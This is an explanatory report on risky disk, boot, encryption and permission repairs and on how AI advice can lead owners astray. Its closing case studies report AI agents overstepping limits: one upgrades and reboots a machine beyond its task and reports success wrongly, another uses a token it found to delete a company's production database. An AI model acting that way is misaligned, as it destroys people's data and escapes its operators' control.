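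At 100 megabytes a second, copying a healthy one-terabyte drive takes nearly three hours, and a failing one can take days. `ddrescue` takes the name of the source first and the destination second. It refuses to write directly to a drive unless the user adds `--force`, which protects an owner who swaps the names while copying to an image file. Copying from one drive to another requires `--force`, so swapping the names then overwrites the only copy of the owner's files with the contents of an empty disk.

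The owner can then repair the copy. `e2fsck` accepts a filesystem image file in place of a device name, and `xfs_repair` does the same with `-f`. The owner should keep one copy untouched and repair a second, so that if the repair fails, they can make a new copy and try again. Btrfs needs extra care because it identifies the parts of a filesystem by an internal number that is the same on the original and the copy. The owner should disconnect the original before mounting the copy, or the system may confuse the two.

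A drive that clicks or keeps disappearing from the system may fail even during this step. If the files are worth the price of professional recovery, the owner should turn the machine off and leave the drive alone.

### RAID arrays and partition tables

Some repairs go wrong one level below the filesystem, in the RAID array. RAID combines several drives so that they act as one, often with enough redundant data to survive the loss of a drive. Wong writes that RAID is meant to reduce downtime, while backups are meant to prevent data loss.

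In a three-drive RAID 5 array, each pair of data blocks has a third block, called parity, on the remaining drive. Each parity bit is 1 if the two data bits differ and 0 if they match. If the data blocks are 1010 and 0110, the parity is 1100. Any one of the three blocks can be calculated from the other two.

Suppose the drive that holds this parity block comes loose. The array keeps running on the other two, and the owner saves a file that changes the first block from 1010 to 0011. The parity on the loose drive is now out of date. Later the machine restarts, the drive reconnects, and the array doesn't start. At this point all the data are intact on the two drives that stayed connected.

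The Linux command `mdadm --assemble` starts an existing array. It compares the update counts stored on the drives and normally leaves out the one that is behind. `mdadm --create` makes a new array and replaces those counts with fresh ones, so the outdated drive looks as current as the others. If the new array then rebuilds the second drive from the other two, it combines 0011 with the old parity, 1100, and overwrites the correct block, 0110, with 1111. The same error occurs wherever the data changed after the drive came loose.

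Re-creating the array also erases the record of how the drives fit together. If the owner lists them in the wrong order, the array may start but its contents will be scrambled, and a filesystem checker will find errors everywhere. Letting the checker "repair" those errors could ruin data that the wrong order had not damaged. `mdadm --examine` displays the existing records without changing them, and the owner should save its output before trying anything else. Experts sometimes re-create an array on purpose, with an option that prevents the rebuild, but they have those records and preferably work on copies of the drives.

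A partition table lists where each partition on a disk begins and ends. If it is lost or damaged, the filesystems may be unharmed, and a new table with exactly the same boundaries can make them accessible again. The common GPT format keeps a spare copy of the table at the end of the disk for this purpose. If the new table gives the wrong starting point for a partition, the system will look for the filesystem in the wrong place and find nothing. The owner can still correct the table, and saving the old one with `sfdisk --dump` beforehand makes this easy.

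The next command usually causes the real loss. A partition with no recognisable filesystem looks empty, so the owner, an assistant or the operating system may propose formatting it. Windows can offer to format a healthy Linux partition because it can't read the filesystem. Tests by Vieyra and colleagues showed that formatting a solid-state drive often erases the old contents as well. Encrypted partitions can also look empty, and overwriting the small header at the start of one may make everything in it unreadable (a later section covers this). Before formatting anything, an owner should compare the size of the "empty" partition with the size of whatever is missing.

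### Cases involving AI advice

There is little evidence that AI advice has led to this kind of loss. The repair that followed Brave's diagnosis in the Fedora case worked. The Munich data recovery specialist's account concerns repeated tests and restarts but doesn't establish how much they added to the original damage. The Eclectic Light Company's article reports no lost files. None of these sources shows a filesystem checker destroying data after being run on an AI system's recommendation.

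Such cases would be hard to prove even if they were common, because after a checker has deleted records from a damaged disk, the owner usually can't tell which files the original fault destroyed and which the repair removed. With an image made before the repair, the owner could tell the difference and also start again from the image.

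## Bootloader and firmware repair

When the laptop stops at `Failed to mount /sysroot`, the bootloader has already loaded the kernel and the boot image. Reinstalling the bootloader is therefore unlikely to help, although its settings may contain a wrong disk identifier. Microsoft's *Advanced troubleshooting for Windows boot problems* similarly begins with working out whether a Windows machine reached the firmware, the boot manager, the loader or the kernel, because each needs different troubleshooting. Repairing the wrong part can leave a machine unable to start even though every personal file is intact.

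### Two ways to start a PC

Older PCs use BIOS firmware, which runs a small piece of code from the first sector of a disk. GRUB, the usual Linux bootloader, is too big to fit there. LibreTexts' *GRUB2 Install* explains that its installer writes a tiny program to the first 440 bytes, including the number of the sector where the next part of GRUB begins. According to ArchWiki's *GRUB*, that part goes in the gap before the first partition on disks with the old MBR partition table. On GPT disks, it needs a small partition of its own, called the BIOS boot partition.

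UEFI firmware ignores that code and uses boot entries stored in its own memory to find and open a file on the EFI partition. If no entry works, it can try a standard fallback file, `\EFI\BOOT\BOOTX64.EFI`. A missing file or a missing entry can therefore prevent a UEFI machine from starting.

Many UEFI machines can also imitate a BIOS, so a recovery USB stick may start in either mode. If it starts in BIOS mode on a UEFI laptop, it can't add a firmware boot entry, and `grub-install` may select its BIOS version and report that the disk has no BIOS boot partition. An assistant that sees only this error could tell the owner to create one, which would change a partition table that was fine. The right fix is to restart the laptop from the stick in UEFI mode. On Linux, the folder `/sys/firmware/efi` exists only if the current session started in UEFI mode.

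Windows repair commands can report success when run in the wrong mode. According to Easy2Boot's *How to fix a Windows boot issue*, `bootrec /fixmbr` and `bootrec /fixboot` appear to work on a UEFI disk even if the recovery stick was started in BIOS mode. On Microsoft's Q&A support forum, someone trying to repair an unbootable Windows disk wasn't sure which type of disk it was or whether that mattered.

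The Windows repair option `/fixmbr` is riskiest on an old BIOS machine with both Windows and Linux. An archived Microsoft support article at PKI Solutions explains that it replaces the boot code, leaves the partition table alone, and can remove "nonstandard code". The code installed by GRUB, a Linux bootloader, is nonstandard in this sense. After the command runs, Windows may start normally while Linux can't start, even though its files are unchanged.

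### What each repair depends on

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that blocks boot programs that lack an approved signature. The BCD store is the file where Windows lists the operating systems it can start.

| Repair | What it changes | Facts to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling GRUB | The boot code or file, and usually a firmware entry | Boot mode; the disk (BIOS) or EFI partition (UEFI); whether `/boot` is a separate partition and mounted; Secure Boot; encryption; other systems the menu should list |
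| Rebuilding the boot image | One file, usually in `/boot` | Kernel version; the tool this Linux version uses; whether the right `/boot` is mounted; disk encryption; Secure Boot, if the image is part of a signed file; which installed Linux it belongs to |
| Editing boot entries | The firmware's list, or GRUB's settings | Boot mode; the disk and partition each entry refers to; whether Secure Boot accepts the file; encryption; which entry starts each system |
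| `bootrec` | Boot code or the BCD store | Boot mode; the Windows disk and system partition; Secure Boot; whether BitLocker is on; any Linux system on the machine |
| `bcdboot` | Windows boot files, the BCD store and the firmware's boot order | The same facts as for `bootrec`, plus the current drive letters |
| Recovery on Apple silicon | macOS, the firmware or the whole internal drive | Type of processor; the disk and macOS installation; startup security setting; encryption and the password; other systems; whether the option erases data |

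### Repairing Linux startup

To reinstall GRUB from a recovery medium, the owner mounts the installed system's root filesystem, then mounts the boot and EFI partitions where that system expects them. Running `chroot` makes later commands use the installed system's files instead of the recovery medium's. The owner then runs `grub-install` and generates a new boot menu. ArchWiki recommends doing this inside the `chroot` because the menu generator may not find the right root filesystem otherwise.

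If the owner forgets to mount a separate `/boot` partition, the repair can fail without an error. The commands write to an ordinary folder of the same name instead, and the new boot menu may list no kernels because they are all on the unmounted partition.

On a BIOS machine, `grub-install` needs the name of a whole disk, such as `/dev/sda`. If the owner names the wrong one, the original fault remains and the other disk may lose its boot code. On UEFI, GRUB ignores any disk name and uses the mounted EFI partition, so checking the disk name does not help if the wrong EFI partition is mounted. Arch Linux's manual page for `grub-install` also lists `--force`, which installs GRUB even if the program detects problems. If an assistant suggests adding it to get past an error, the owner should first find out what the error means.

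With Secure Boot on, a computer can fail to boot even after GRUB installs successfully. Many Linux systems start GRUB through shim, a small signed program. According to ArchWiki, shim won't start GRUB if the GRUB file lacks a block of version data called SBAT. GRUB can also stop with the error "prohibited by secure boot policy" if it needs a module that isn't built in. The right repair method depends on the distribution. On Fedora with UEFI, the owner normally reinstalls the packages that contain the signed files instead of running `grub2-install`. Turning Secure Boot off may get Linux started again, but on a machine that also has Windows it can trigger a prompt for the BitLocker key.

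If `/boot` is encrypted, GRUB has to unlock it before it can read the menu, and the owner must turn on unlocking support before reinstalling GRUB. ArchWiki also notes that a prerelease of GRUB 2.12 has limited support for LUKS2, the newer Linux encryption format.

After a successful repair, Windows may be missing from GRUB's menu. The menu generator doesn't detect other systems unless the owner has enabled a tool called `os-prober` and mounted those systems' partitions. The Windows installation is still there, but the danger is that the owner thinks it is gone and reinstalls it over their files.

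For the laptop, rebuilding the boot image is more likely to help than reinstalling GRUB. Ubuntu does this with `update-initramfs`, Fedora with `dracut` and Arch usually with `mkinitcpio`. By default, `dracut` builds an image for the running kernel. During a rescue that is the USB stick's kernel, so the owner has to specify the installed kernel's version. Copying the old image first preserves the evidence and lets the owner undo the change.

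SER, a user of the social network Damus, described such a rescue after a remote upgrade left a machine able to start only into its firmware settings. The rescue took less than an hour, most of it spent working out which tool built the boot image and where to mount the boot partition. SER also updated every package before rebuilding the image, so it is unclear from the account which step fixed the fault.

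Booting an older kernel can make a rescue unnecessary. In *Ubuntu kernel upgrade borked my machine*, Holmes describes spending an hour and a half, around the time of Ubuntu 21.10, on a computer that would not get past unlocking its disk. An apparent firmware bug stopped him from setting a USB stick as the first boot device, but he eventually reached the GRUB menu and started the previous kernel, which worked. He then changed the menu's delay from zero to five seconds so that he could reach it next time.

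GRUB also lets the owner test a suspected wrong identifier before changing anything permanently. Pressing `e` on a menu entry opens its settings, and any change made there applies only to that boot. If the laptop starts with the corrected identifier, that is good evidence for the diagnosis.

The owner can similarly try a firmware boot entry with `efibootmgr --bootnext` followed by the entry's number, which selects it for the next start only and doesn't change the permanent boot order. `efibootmgr -v` lists the entries without changing them, and a photograph of the list makes most mistakes easy to correct. Deleting an entry doesn't delete its boot file. According to ArchWiki, a firmware update can also delete entries, so a laptop that suddenly reports nothing to boot from may need only a new entry. If the firmware won't save one, its list may be full, or a setting such as "Boot Order Lock"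 on ThinkPads may be on.

### Repairing Windows startup

Microsoft recommends starting with Startup Repair, which examines the startup logs, attempts a fix and records its work in `Srttrail.txt`. Microsoft's *Windows recovery environment* also lists an option in the current recovery menu to uninstall recent updates. Both are better first steps than a series of typed commands, although Startup Repair changes the system.

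The next step is often `bootrec /rebuildbcd`, which creates a new list of Windows installations. Microsoft's instructions are to export the old BCD store first and then rename it, but the file to be renamed is `c:\boot\bcd`, the BIOS location. Microsoft's *BCDBoot Command-Line Options* lists the location of the UEFI boot files as `\Efi\Microsoft\Boot` on the EFI partition. Someone who copies the rename command on a current laptop may therefore get a "file not found" error and take it as proof that the store is missing.

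The second tool, `bcdboot`, copies boot files from an installed Windows to the system partition. By default, it replaces the existing BCD entry for that Windows and puts Windows first in the firmware's boot order. A laptop that also has Linux may then start straight into Windows, as if the repair had deleted Linux. The `/p` option keeps the existing firmware order. When the owner specifies the system partition with `/s`, `bcdboot` creates no firmware entry and relies on the fallback file.

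Drive letters often cause mistakes because the recovery environment may call the Windows partition `D:` instead of the usual `C:`. Microsoft has the reader list the volumes first. Dell's *How to Repair the EFI Bootloader on a GPT Hard Drive*, last modified in April 2026, recommends a full backup and keeps the old BCD file under a new name, but its commands assume that Windows is on disk 0, which may be wrong on a machine with two drives. The repair in wiert.me's *Where is the BCD file located in the registry?* (2025) is safer because it begins with commands that list and describe the disks. Easy2Boot also advises unplugging the USB stick before running these commands, since Windows may otherwise put its boot files on the stick.

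Following outdated repair instructions can do more harm than having none. Microsoft's troubleshooting page includes steps to rename the five main files of the registry, the database of settings that Windows needs to start, and replace them with copies from a folder called `RegBack`. According to a note below the steps, Windows stopped filling this folder automatically as of Windows 10 version 1803. An assistant that repeats the steps without the note could leave Windows with no usable registry. The owner can still put the original files back, because the steps rename them instead of deleting them.

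Recent versions of `bcdboot` have a `/bootex` option for the newer boot files that Microsoft introduced while withdrawing Secure Boot trust from vulnerable ones. Boot files copied from an old recovery stick may therefore fail on an updated machine, and an assistant relying on older documentation may not identify the cause.

### Formatting the EFI partition

Microsoft's `bcdboot` repair procedure includes an optional step that formats the system partition. On a machine with only Windows, this is often harmless because the next command recreates the boot files. If the machine also has Linux, formatting usually also erases GRUB and shim, and on some systems the Linux kernel, and `bcdboot` restores none of these.

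The new filesystem also gets a new identifier. Linux normally lists the EFI partition by identifier in its table of filesystems to mount at startup, so even after the owner reinstalls GRUB, Linux may stop because it can't find the old identifier. The repair that brought Windows back has then caused a second fault, though all the documents may still be intact.

A narrower recipe in r-pufky's *Windows Bootloader Missing / Multiple OS* deletes only the `ubuntu` folder from the EFI partition before rebuilding the Windows entries. This is reasonable for someone who has already removed Ubuntu, but anyone still using Ubuntu would lose its bootloader, and repairing Windows doesn't require deleting the folder.

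The worst outcome is data loss from formatting the wrong volume, as when the owner types `D:` for the EFI partition but `D:` holds their photographs. An EFI partition is usually a few hundred megabytes and uses FAT32, so checking the size and filesystem first catches most such mistakes. Copying the EFI partition's files to another drive beforehand takes a minute or two and lets the owner restore them.

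### Recovery on Apple silicon

Apple silicon Macs normally have no GRUB or BCD store to repair. The owner holds the power button until the startup options appear, chooses Options, and can then check the disk or reinstall macOS without erasing personal files. The Eclectic Light Company recounts that ChatGPT suggested an NVRAM reset to Oakley, but that procedure is for Intel Macs.

If the firmware is damaged, the owner needs a second Mac and a cable. "Revive" reinstalls the firmware and recovery system and leaves the user's files alone, while "restore" erases the internal drive. An assistant that confuses the two could cause the owner to lose everything that isn't backed up over a recoverable fault. The owner also needs to know an administrator's password, because recovery may require it to unlock the disk or change the startup security settings. Those settings apply separately to each installed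 system, so a second macOS or Linux installation may need its own repair.

### Why BitLocker asks for a key

BitLocker is the disk encryption built into Windows. On most recent PCs, the key that unlocks the disk depends on a security chip called the TPM, which records what happens during startup. Before each component runs, the computer calculates its hash. The TPM then updates a register:

new value = hash(old value followed by the component's hash)

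Software can't set these TPM registers to chosen values, and any change in the sequence produces a different result. According to SCRT's *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption* (2023), BitLocker saves the expected result on the disk, and the TPM releases the key only if the registers match. With Secure Boot on, BitLocker normally uses registers 7 and 11. Otherwise it uses 0, 2, 4 and 11.

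Repairs affect the two sets differently. Register 7 mainly reflects Secure Boot's settings and the certificates that approved the boot files, so an ordinary firmware update may leave it unchanged. Registers 0 and 4 reflect the firmware and the boot manager, so changing either is much more likely to alter those registers. Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs* notes that an extra certificate in the boot sequence stops BitLocker from using register 7. Starting Windows through GRUB can add such a certificate.

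This protection works as intended when someone tampers with a stolen laptop. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*, installing malicious boot software changes the measurements, so the TPM withholds the key. A legitimate repair can also change them. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists changes to the boot manager or partition table, firmware upgrades and clearing the TPM among the events that can trigger recovery. Windows then asks for a 48-digit recovery password, commonly called the recovery key.

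The owner should find that key before attempting any repair, since the repair may require it. Starting the recovery environment from a repair disk leaves the drive locked until someone enters the key. The built-in recovery environment can sometimes unlock the drive automatically if its own files are unchanged, so it is worth trying before a repair disk. If no copy of the key exists, the owner's files may be lost for good (the next section covers this).

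Many owners may not know they have a recovery key. Windows 11 can encrypt the drive during setup and activate the protection when the user signs in with a Microsoft account, and version 24H2 extended this to more hardware. On home machines the key is usually in that account, which the owner should be able to reach from a phone. While Windows still runs, `manage-bde -protectors -get C:` shows the registers in use and the recovery password. The owner should save the password somewhere other than the encrypted drive.

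For a planned firmware change, Microsoft recommends suspending BitLocker, making the change, restarting and then resuming protection. The drive stays encrypted throughout. Suspension normally ends at the next restart, so an update that restarts the computer several times needs a suspension with a higher restart count. These steps require a Windows installation that still starts.

In April 2026, a user on Microsoft Q&A (2026) reported that BitLocker kept asking for the recovery key after a BIOS update. A moderator said the TPM probably still had the expected values from before the update. A reply labelled as AI-written to a similar question on Microsoft Q&A (2026) recommended checking BitLocker's status and event log first. That was good advice, but the person could follow it only because they could already unlock the drive with the key. Microsoft's *Prompted for BitLocker recovery key after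 installing updates to Surface UEFI* recommends restoring Secure Boot's default settings while BitLocker is suspended, to avoid further prompts.

### The Shlegeris case of 2024

The best-documented case of an AI agent leaving a machine unable to boot dates from September 2024. Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had written a script that let Anthropic's Claude run commands from his laptop. He published the session in *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024).

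He asked the agent only to connect to a computer on his home network, but his standing instructions were to continue without asking whenever possible, and they allowed it to install software without permission. After connecting, the agent inspected the disk, running programs and logs, found available updates, and began upgrading the machine. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* notes that the account needed no password to connect and had administrator rights.

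The upgrade included a new Linux kernel. While the package manager was still configuring it, the agent advised letting the process finish and gave a command to restart the machine afterwards. Shlegeris's script automatically ran commands from the agent's replies. The machine went offline, and two minutes later it was back on the old kernel with an uptime of one minute. One commenter blamed the script's automatic execution of commands. The script had probably restarted the machine before the upgrade finished (a later section covers interrupted upgrades).

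The agent reported that the upgrade had succeeded. It then noticed that the new kernel was missing from both the list of fully installed packages and the boot menu, and decided that GRUB's configuration was out of date. Its check of `/boot` had listed the kernel files but not the boot images. It ran `update-grub`, which found three kernels but boot images for only the two older ones. The agent took this as success and restarted the machine, which never came back online.

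The log strongly suggests that the new kernel had no boot image, though Shlegeris doesn't give this as the cause. If so, the machine had kept booting because the boot menu left out the unfinished kernel, and updating the menu made that kernel the default. The decisive evidence was on screen before the second restart, when the machine still worked and the agent could have finished the installation.

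Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* describes the original task as routine updates and security settings, but the log contradicts this. It also quotes Shlegeris's post, in which he says he returned after ten minutes and was "amused enough to just let it continue". So he could have stopped the agent before the last restart, but chose not to.

Nothing in the log suggests that he lost any files. Someone with a screen and keyboard could probably have started an older kernel from the menu, but the agent had no access to the machine until Linux and its network connection were running. One incident with a 2024 model and unusually permissive instructions can't show how often current agents make such mistakes. Remote access remains difficult even when the work goes well. In *Claude Code Off the Laptop*, k4therin2 let Claude shrink a Windows partition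 remotely to make room for Linux, but had to sit at the machine for the installation itself.

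## Passwords, permissions and encryption keys

When a computer starts normally but rejects its owner's password, resetting the password is often good advice. Whether this is safe depends on what the password does. Some passwords only prove identity, but others unlock a key that decrypts data. If a reset loses access to that key, the data become unreadable.

An email password proves identity, so the provider, which holds the messages, can accept a new one once the owner has proved who they are in another way. This doesn't work for an encrypted disk, because nobody holds a readable copy of the files. BitLocker may require its recovery key after a boot repair, and if no copy of that key exists, neither Microsoft nor a repair shop can decrypt the files.

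To tell the two apart, the owner can ask whether someone with full control of the disk could read the files without the secret. On a Linux laptop without disk encryption, they could. An owner who has forgotten the login password, or a thief, can start from a recovery USB stick, mount the system and set a new password with `passwd`. If the disk is encrypted, neither can get in this way.

One password often does both jobs, and an error such as "incorrect password" doesn't reveal whether any data depend on it.

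### Resetting a Windows password

Windows and many Windows programs protect stored secrets with the Data Protection API (DPAPI). According to Microsoft's *How to troubleshoot the Data Protection API (DPAPI)*, each user has one or more random master keys, which protect saved passwords and private keys. Windows encrypts the master keys with a value derived from the login password.

When a user changes their password, Windows decrypts the master keys with the old password and encrypts them again with the new one. An administrator who resets a forgotten password doesn't have the old one, so Windows can't re-encrypt the keys. The user can log in with the new password, but the master keys are still encrypted with the old one.

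The Encrypting File System (EFS), which encrypts individual files, depends on the same keys. Each file has its own key, and Microsoft's *Back up the recovery agent Encrypting File System (EFS) private key* explains that normally only the user's private key can unlock that file key. The password unlocks the master key, which unlocks the private key, which unlocks the file's key. Resetting the password leaves the master key locked, so the file becomes unreadable even though the file itself has not changed.

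Microsoft's *Set Password for &lt;User&gt; Dialog Box*, a help page for Windows 7 and server versions of that period, says that resetting a password makes data such as encrypted email, saved internet passwords and encrypted files inaccessible. To avoid that loss, it advises against a reset and instead recommends a password reset disk, which the user has to make beforehand.

The loss can sometimes be reversed. Windows keeps master keys that it can't decrypt, so a user who remembers the last password before the reset can restore access by setting the account back to it. A recovery agent, a second key holder for EFS, can also decrypt the files, but only if the agent was in place when Windows encrypted them, because that is when Windows attaches the agent's copy of each file's key.

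On an office network, the same password reset may do no harm. If the account belongs to a Windows domain, which manages a company's users centrally, Windows keeps a second copy of each master key, which the domain's servers can unlock. An assistant that knows only that a Windows user has forgotten a password can't tell whether the account belongs to a domain. Reinstalling Windows on a standalone computer doesn't solve the problem either. According to Microsoft's DPAPI article, Windows treats a new user with the same name as a different user, who can't decrypt the old user's secrets.

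That article covers Windows 2000 to Server 2003, but Windows 11 still warns that a password reset "might cause irreversible loss of information". In *reset password*, a thread on a Windows 11 forum, bsammon asked what the warning meant. One person expected Windows to delete everything belonging to the user, while another wrote that no data would be lost. A third found Microsoft's explanation that the user may lose access to encrypted data.

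The person who found that explanation also noted that Netplwiz, a different Windows tool for resetting passwords, gives no warning. bsammon suspected that the `net` command doesn't either, and wondered whether that made it safer. It probably doesn't, because any method that sets a new password without the old one leaves the master keys locked. An assistant that prefers typed commands may therefore cause the owner to miss the only warning. Other companies' encryption programs can depend on DPAPI too. On a support page, the security company ESET attributes a login error in its own product to a forced Windows reset, so an owner may first notice the damage as a fault in a different program.

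### Keychains and the TPM

A Mac's login keychain stores passwords, certificates and private keys, and normally has the same password as the user's account. After someone resets the account password, the keychain still needs the old one, and the Mac may keep asking for it. An assistant can suggest "Reset Default Keychains", which stops these prompts by creating an empty keychain. Passwords that iCloud has synchronized can come back, but a private key stored only on that Mac may not.

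An owner who remembers the old password can unlock the keychain with it and then change the keychain's password to match the new login. Otherwise, they should copy the folder `~/Library/Keychains` before the reset, because they may find the old password later. GNOME, a common Linux desktop, has a similar keyring. The laptop owner who sets a new login password from a recovery USB stick can open their documents again but will probably find the keyring locked.

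Clearing the TPM, the security chip that releases BitLocker's key at startup, can cause a less obvious loss. Microsoft 365 apps sometimes report that the chip has malfunctioned, and online advice often recommends clearing it. Doing so changes nothing on the disk, but it destroys the secret in the chip that other keys depend on. The owner can set up a new Windows Hello PIN because the PIN only proves identity. BitLocker will need its recovery key, and if the owner can't find it, every file on the drive will be unreadable.

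The owner should find the recovery key and check that its identifier matches the drive before clearing the TPM. Damaged sign-in data can also cause the error, in which case clearing the TPM puts the files at risk without addressing the cause. Some Linux systems also use the TPM to unlock an encrypted disk. If the disk has a passphrase as well, the owner can still use it to unlock the disk after the TPM has lost its keys.

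### Overwriting a LUKS header

LUKS is the standard disk encryption on Linux, and `cryptsetup` is the program that manages it. When someone creates an encrypted partition, `cryptsetup` generates a random volume key, which encrypts all the data. It then stores an encrypted copy of that key in a slot in the header, at the start of the partition. The passphrase decrypts this copy.

This design lets an owner change the passphrase in seconds, since only the slot has to change. But it also means the passphrase alone can't decrypt the disk. If something overwrites all the slots and no copy exists, even an owner who knows the passphrase loses the data. LUKS also spreads each stored key over a larger area so that destroying any part of it destroys the key. The current version, LUKS2, keeps two copies of the header's descriptive records but only one of each slot.

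Suppose the owner tries to unlock the disk and gets the error "not a valid LUKS device". They may have named the wrong partition, the header may be damaged, or the partition may never have been encrypted. An assistant might suggest `cryptsetup luksFormat`, which creates a valid LUKS device but writes a new header with a new volume key, so reusing the old passphrase won't recover the old files. `lsblk -f` labels encrypted partitions `crypto_LUKS`, so it would reveal a wrong partition name without changing anything.

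The cryptsetup project's FAQ warns that a damaged header means permanent loss of all data unless the owner has a backup of it. It also warns that people have mistaken an installer's option to create an encrypted partition for one that opens an existing partition. The command for a backup is:

`cryptsetup luksHeaderBackup /dev/sdXX --header-backup-file header.img`

A LUKS2 header backup is usually about 16 megabytes, and the owner should store it on another device. It needs protection because, according to the cryptsetup manual, anyone with the backup and a passphrase that was valid when the owner made it can decrypt the disk, even if the owner has since changed the passphrase. The `luksHeaderRestore` command replaces the current header, so restoring an old backup brings back the old passphrases, and restoring a backup from a different disk can destroy a good header.

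If someone overwrites an encrypted disk's header while the disk is unlocked, the owner should not restart the machine. The kernel still holds the volume key in memory, so the files may remain readable until the machine shuts down. The owner can copy them to another drive before then.

### Locking out the only administrator

The login files on a Linux machine contain no personal data, but a mistake in one can stop the owner from administering the machine. Four are common targets for repairs:

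| File | What it controls | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/etc/sudoers` | Who may use `sudo` | `visudo -c` | A valid rule that leaves the owner out |
| Files in `/etc/pam.d` | How each program verifies a user | No standard syntax check | Everything, until someone tries to log in |
| `/etc/shadow` | Scrambled versions of the passwords | `pwck -r` | A correctly formatted entry for the wrong password |
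| `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` | Remote logins through SSH | `sshd -t` | A valid setting that bars the owner |

Older versions of `sudo` refused to run if the `sudoers` file contained a syntax error. Since version 1.9.3, `sudo` by default ignores the rest of the faulty line and continues. That prevents many lockouts, but not if the faulty line gives the owner administrator rights. The `visudo` command is safer than an ordinary editor because it works on a copy of the file and checks the syntax before replacing the original.

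Changes to PAM, the set of modules that programs use to verify users, are risky because desktop login, `sudo` and SSH often share some of its configuration files. One wrong line can block all three at once. An assistant might suggest editing these files to fix a fingerprint reader, and the owner may not realise that the same edit affects passwords.

A syntax check doesn't show whether the owner will still be able to log in, so administrators also keep a second session open. The owner opens another terminal and starts a root shell with `sudo -i`, then makes the change in the first terminal and tries a new login. If the login fails, the root shell still works and they can put the old file back. They shouldn't close the root shell or restart the machine until the new login has succeeded. The same method works for a remote machine, because reloading the SSH service normally leaves existing connections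 open.

If the only session is already closed, `pkexec visudo` can still repair a broken `sudoers` file on many desktop systems because it gets its permission from a different set of rules. `/etc/shadow-` often contains the previous version of the password file. Otherwise, the owner can correct the file from a recovery medium if they can unlock the disk. With the disk passphrase and a USB stick, this takes perhaps an hour. For a rented server with no console access, recovery may depend on the hosting company.

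### Recursive permission changes

Every Linux file has an owner, a group and a mode, which is a number specifying who may read, change or run it. When a program reports "permission denied", an assistant may suggest `chmod -R 777`, which lets every account do everything to a folder and all its contents. On one folder of photographs, that is careless but rarely serious. On the whole system it can stop the machine from working:

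| File | Usual mode on Ubuntu | Mode afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph | 644 | 777 | Opens as before, but any account can change it |
| A private SSH key | 600 | 777 | SSH refuses to use it |
| `/etc/sudoers` | 440 | 777 | `sudo` refuses to run |
| `/usr/bin/sudo` | 4755 | 777 | The program can no longer act as root |

SSH and `sudo` reject files whose permissions are too open, because another user could have read or altered them. A command meant to give the owner more access can therefore take away their administrator rights.

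The change is hard to reverse because it replaced four different modes with one, and the filesystem keeps no record of the old ones. Fedora's package database records the original modes of packaged files, and `rpm --setperms` can reapply them. On Ubuntu, the owner usually has to reinstall the packages. Neither method restores the modes of files that the owner or a program created later, such as keys, databases and mailboxes.

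`chown -R` assigns everything in a folder to one user. Linux also removes the special mode bit that lets programs such as `sudo` run as root, and giving the files back to root doesn't restore it. One stray space can apply the command to the whole system. `chown -R anna /home/anna` changes one home folder, but `chown -R anna / home/anna` starts with the root folder and everything in it. By default, `rm` refuses to delete everything from the root folder down, but `chown` and `chmod` have no such protection unless the user adds `--preserve-root`.

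Before a recursive change, an owner can save the existing ownership and permissions by running `getfacl -R` on the folder and sending the output to a file, which `setfacl --restore` can later read. In most cases, though, a recursive change is unnecessary, because the fault is often a single folder copied from another computer. `ls -l` lists a file's owner and mode without changing them.

Mac owners who followed the outdated home-permissions advice in Oakley's trials and looked for the missing permissions button would also be one step from a password reset, which can cause keychain problems. According to The Eclectic Light Company, the answer also recommended another permissions tool, then reinstalling macOS.

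### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

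Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the software for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The usual fix is to correct or reissue the credential, which leaves stored data alone. The agent decided instead to delete a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to act for an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send one `volumeDelete` request, which erased the live database and its backups, all stored on that volume, in nine seconds.

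Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the token and the request. It says only that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and doesn't mention a credential mismatch, so Crane is the only source for the mismatch.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Live Science cautions that a model's apology is generated text and doesn't show that the model understood what it did. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, although the deletion is not in doubt.

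The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. That Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that couldn't see their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, dated 27 April, and describes the restoration as apparently complete.

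The two companies disagreed about the backups. Crane complained that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. According to the documentation he quoted, wiping a volume deletes them all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" elsewhere, whether or not customers set up their own, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane was right that he couldn't rely on the copies he could see, but a copy he apparently didn't know about saved his data.

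Such a copy may not help after a different kind of deletion. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables from inside a database asked for the same recovery. Someone replied that the cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway had safeguards for that.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each had full power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and the token in this case had the widest access. None of those limits restricts a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains. Crane therefore seems to have been wrong that no limits existed, but right that he had no simple way to create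 the token he thought he had.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" granted a token with full permissions was to blame. Nobody handed the agent the token, but it was in a file the agent could read, so both descriptions fit the facts.

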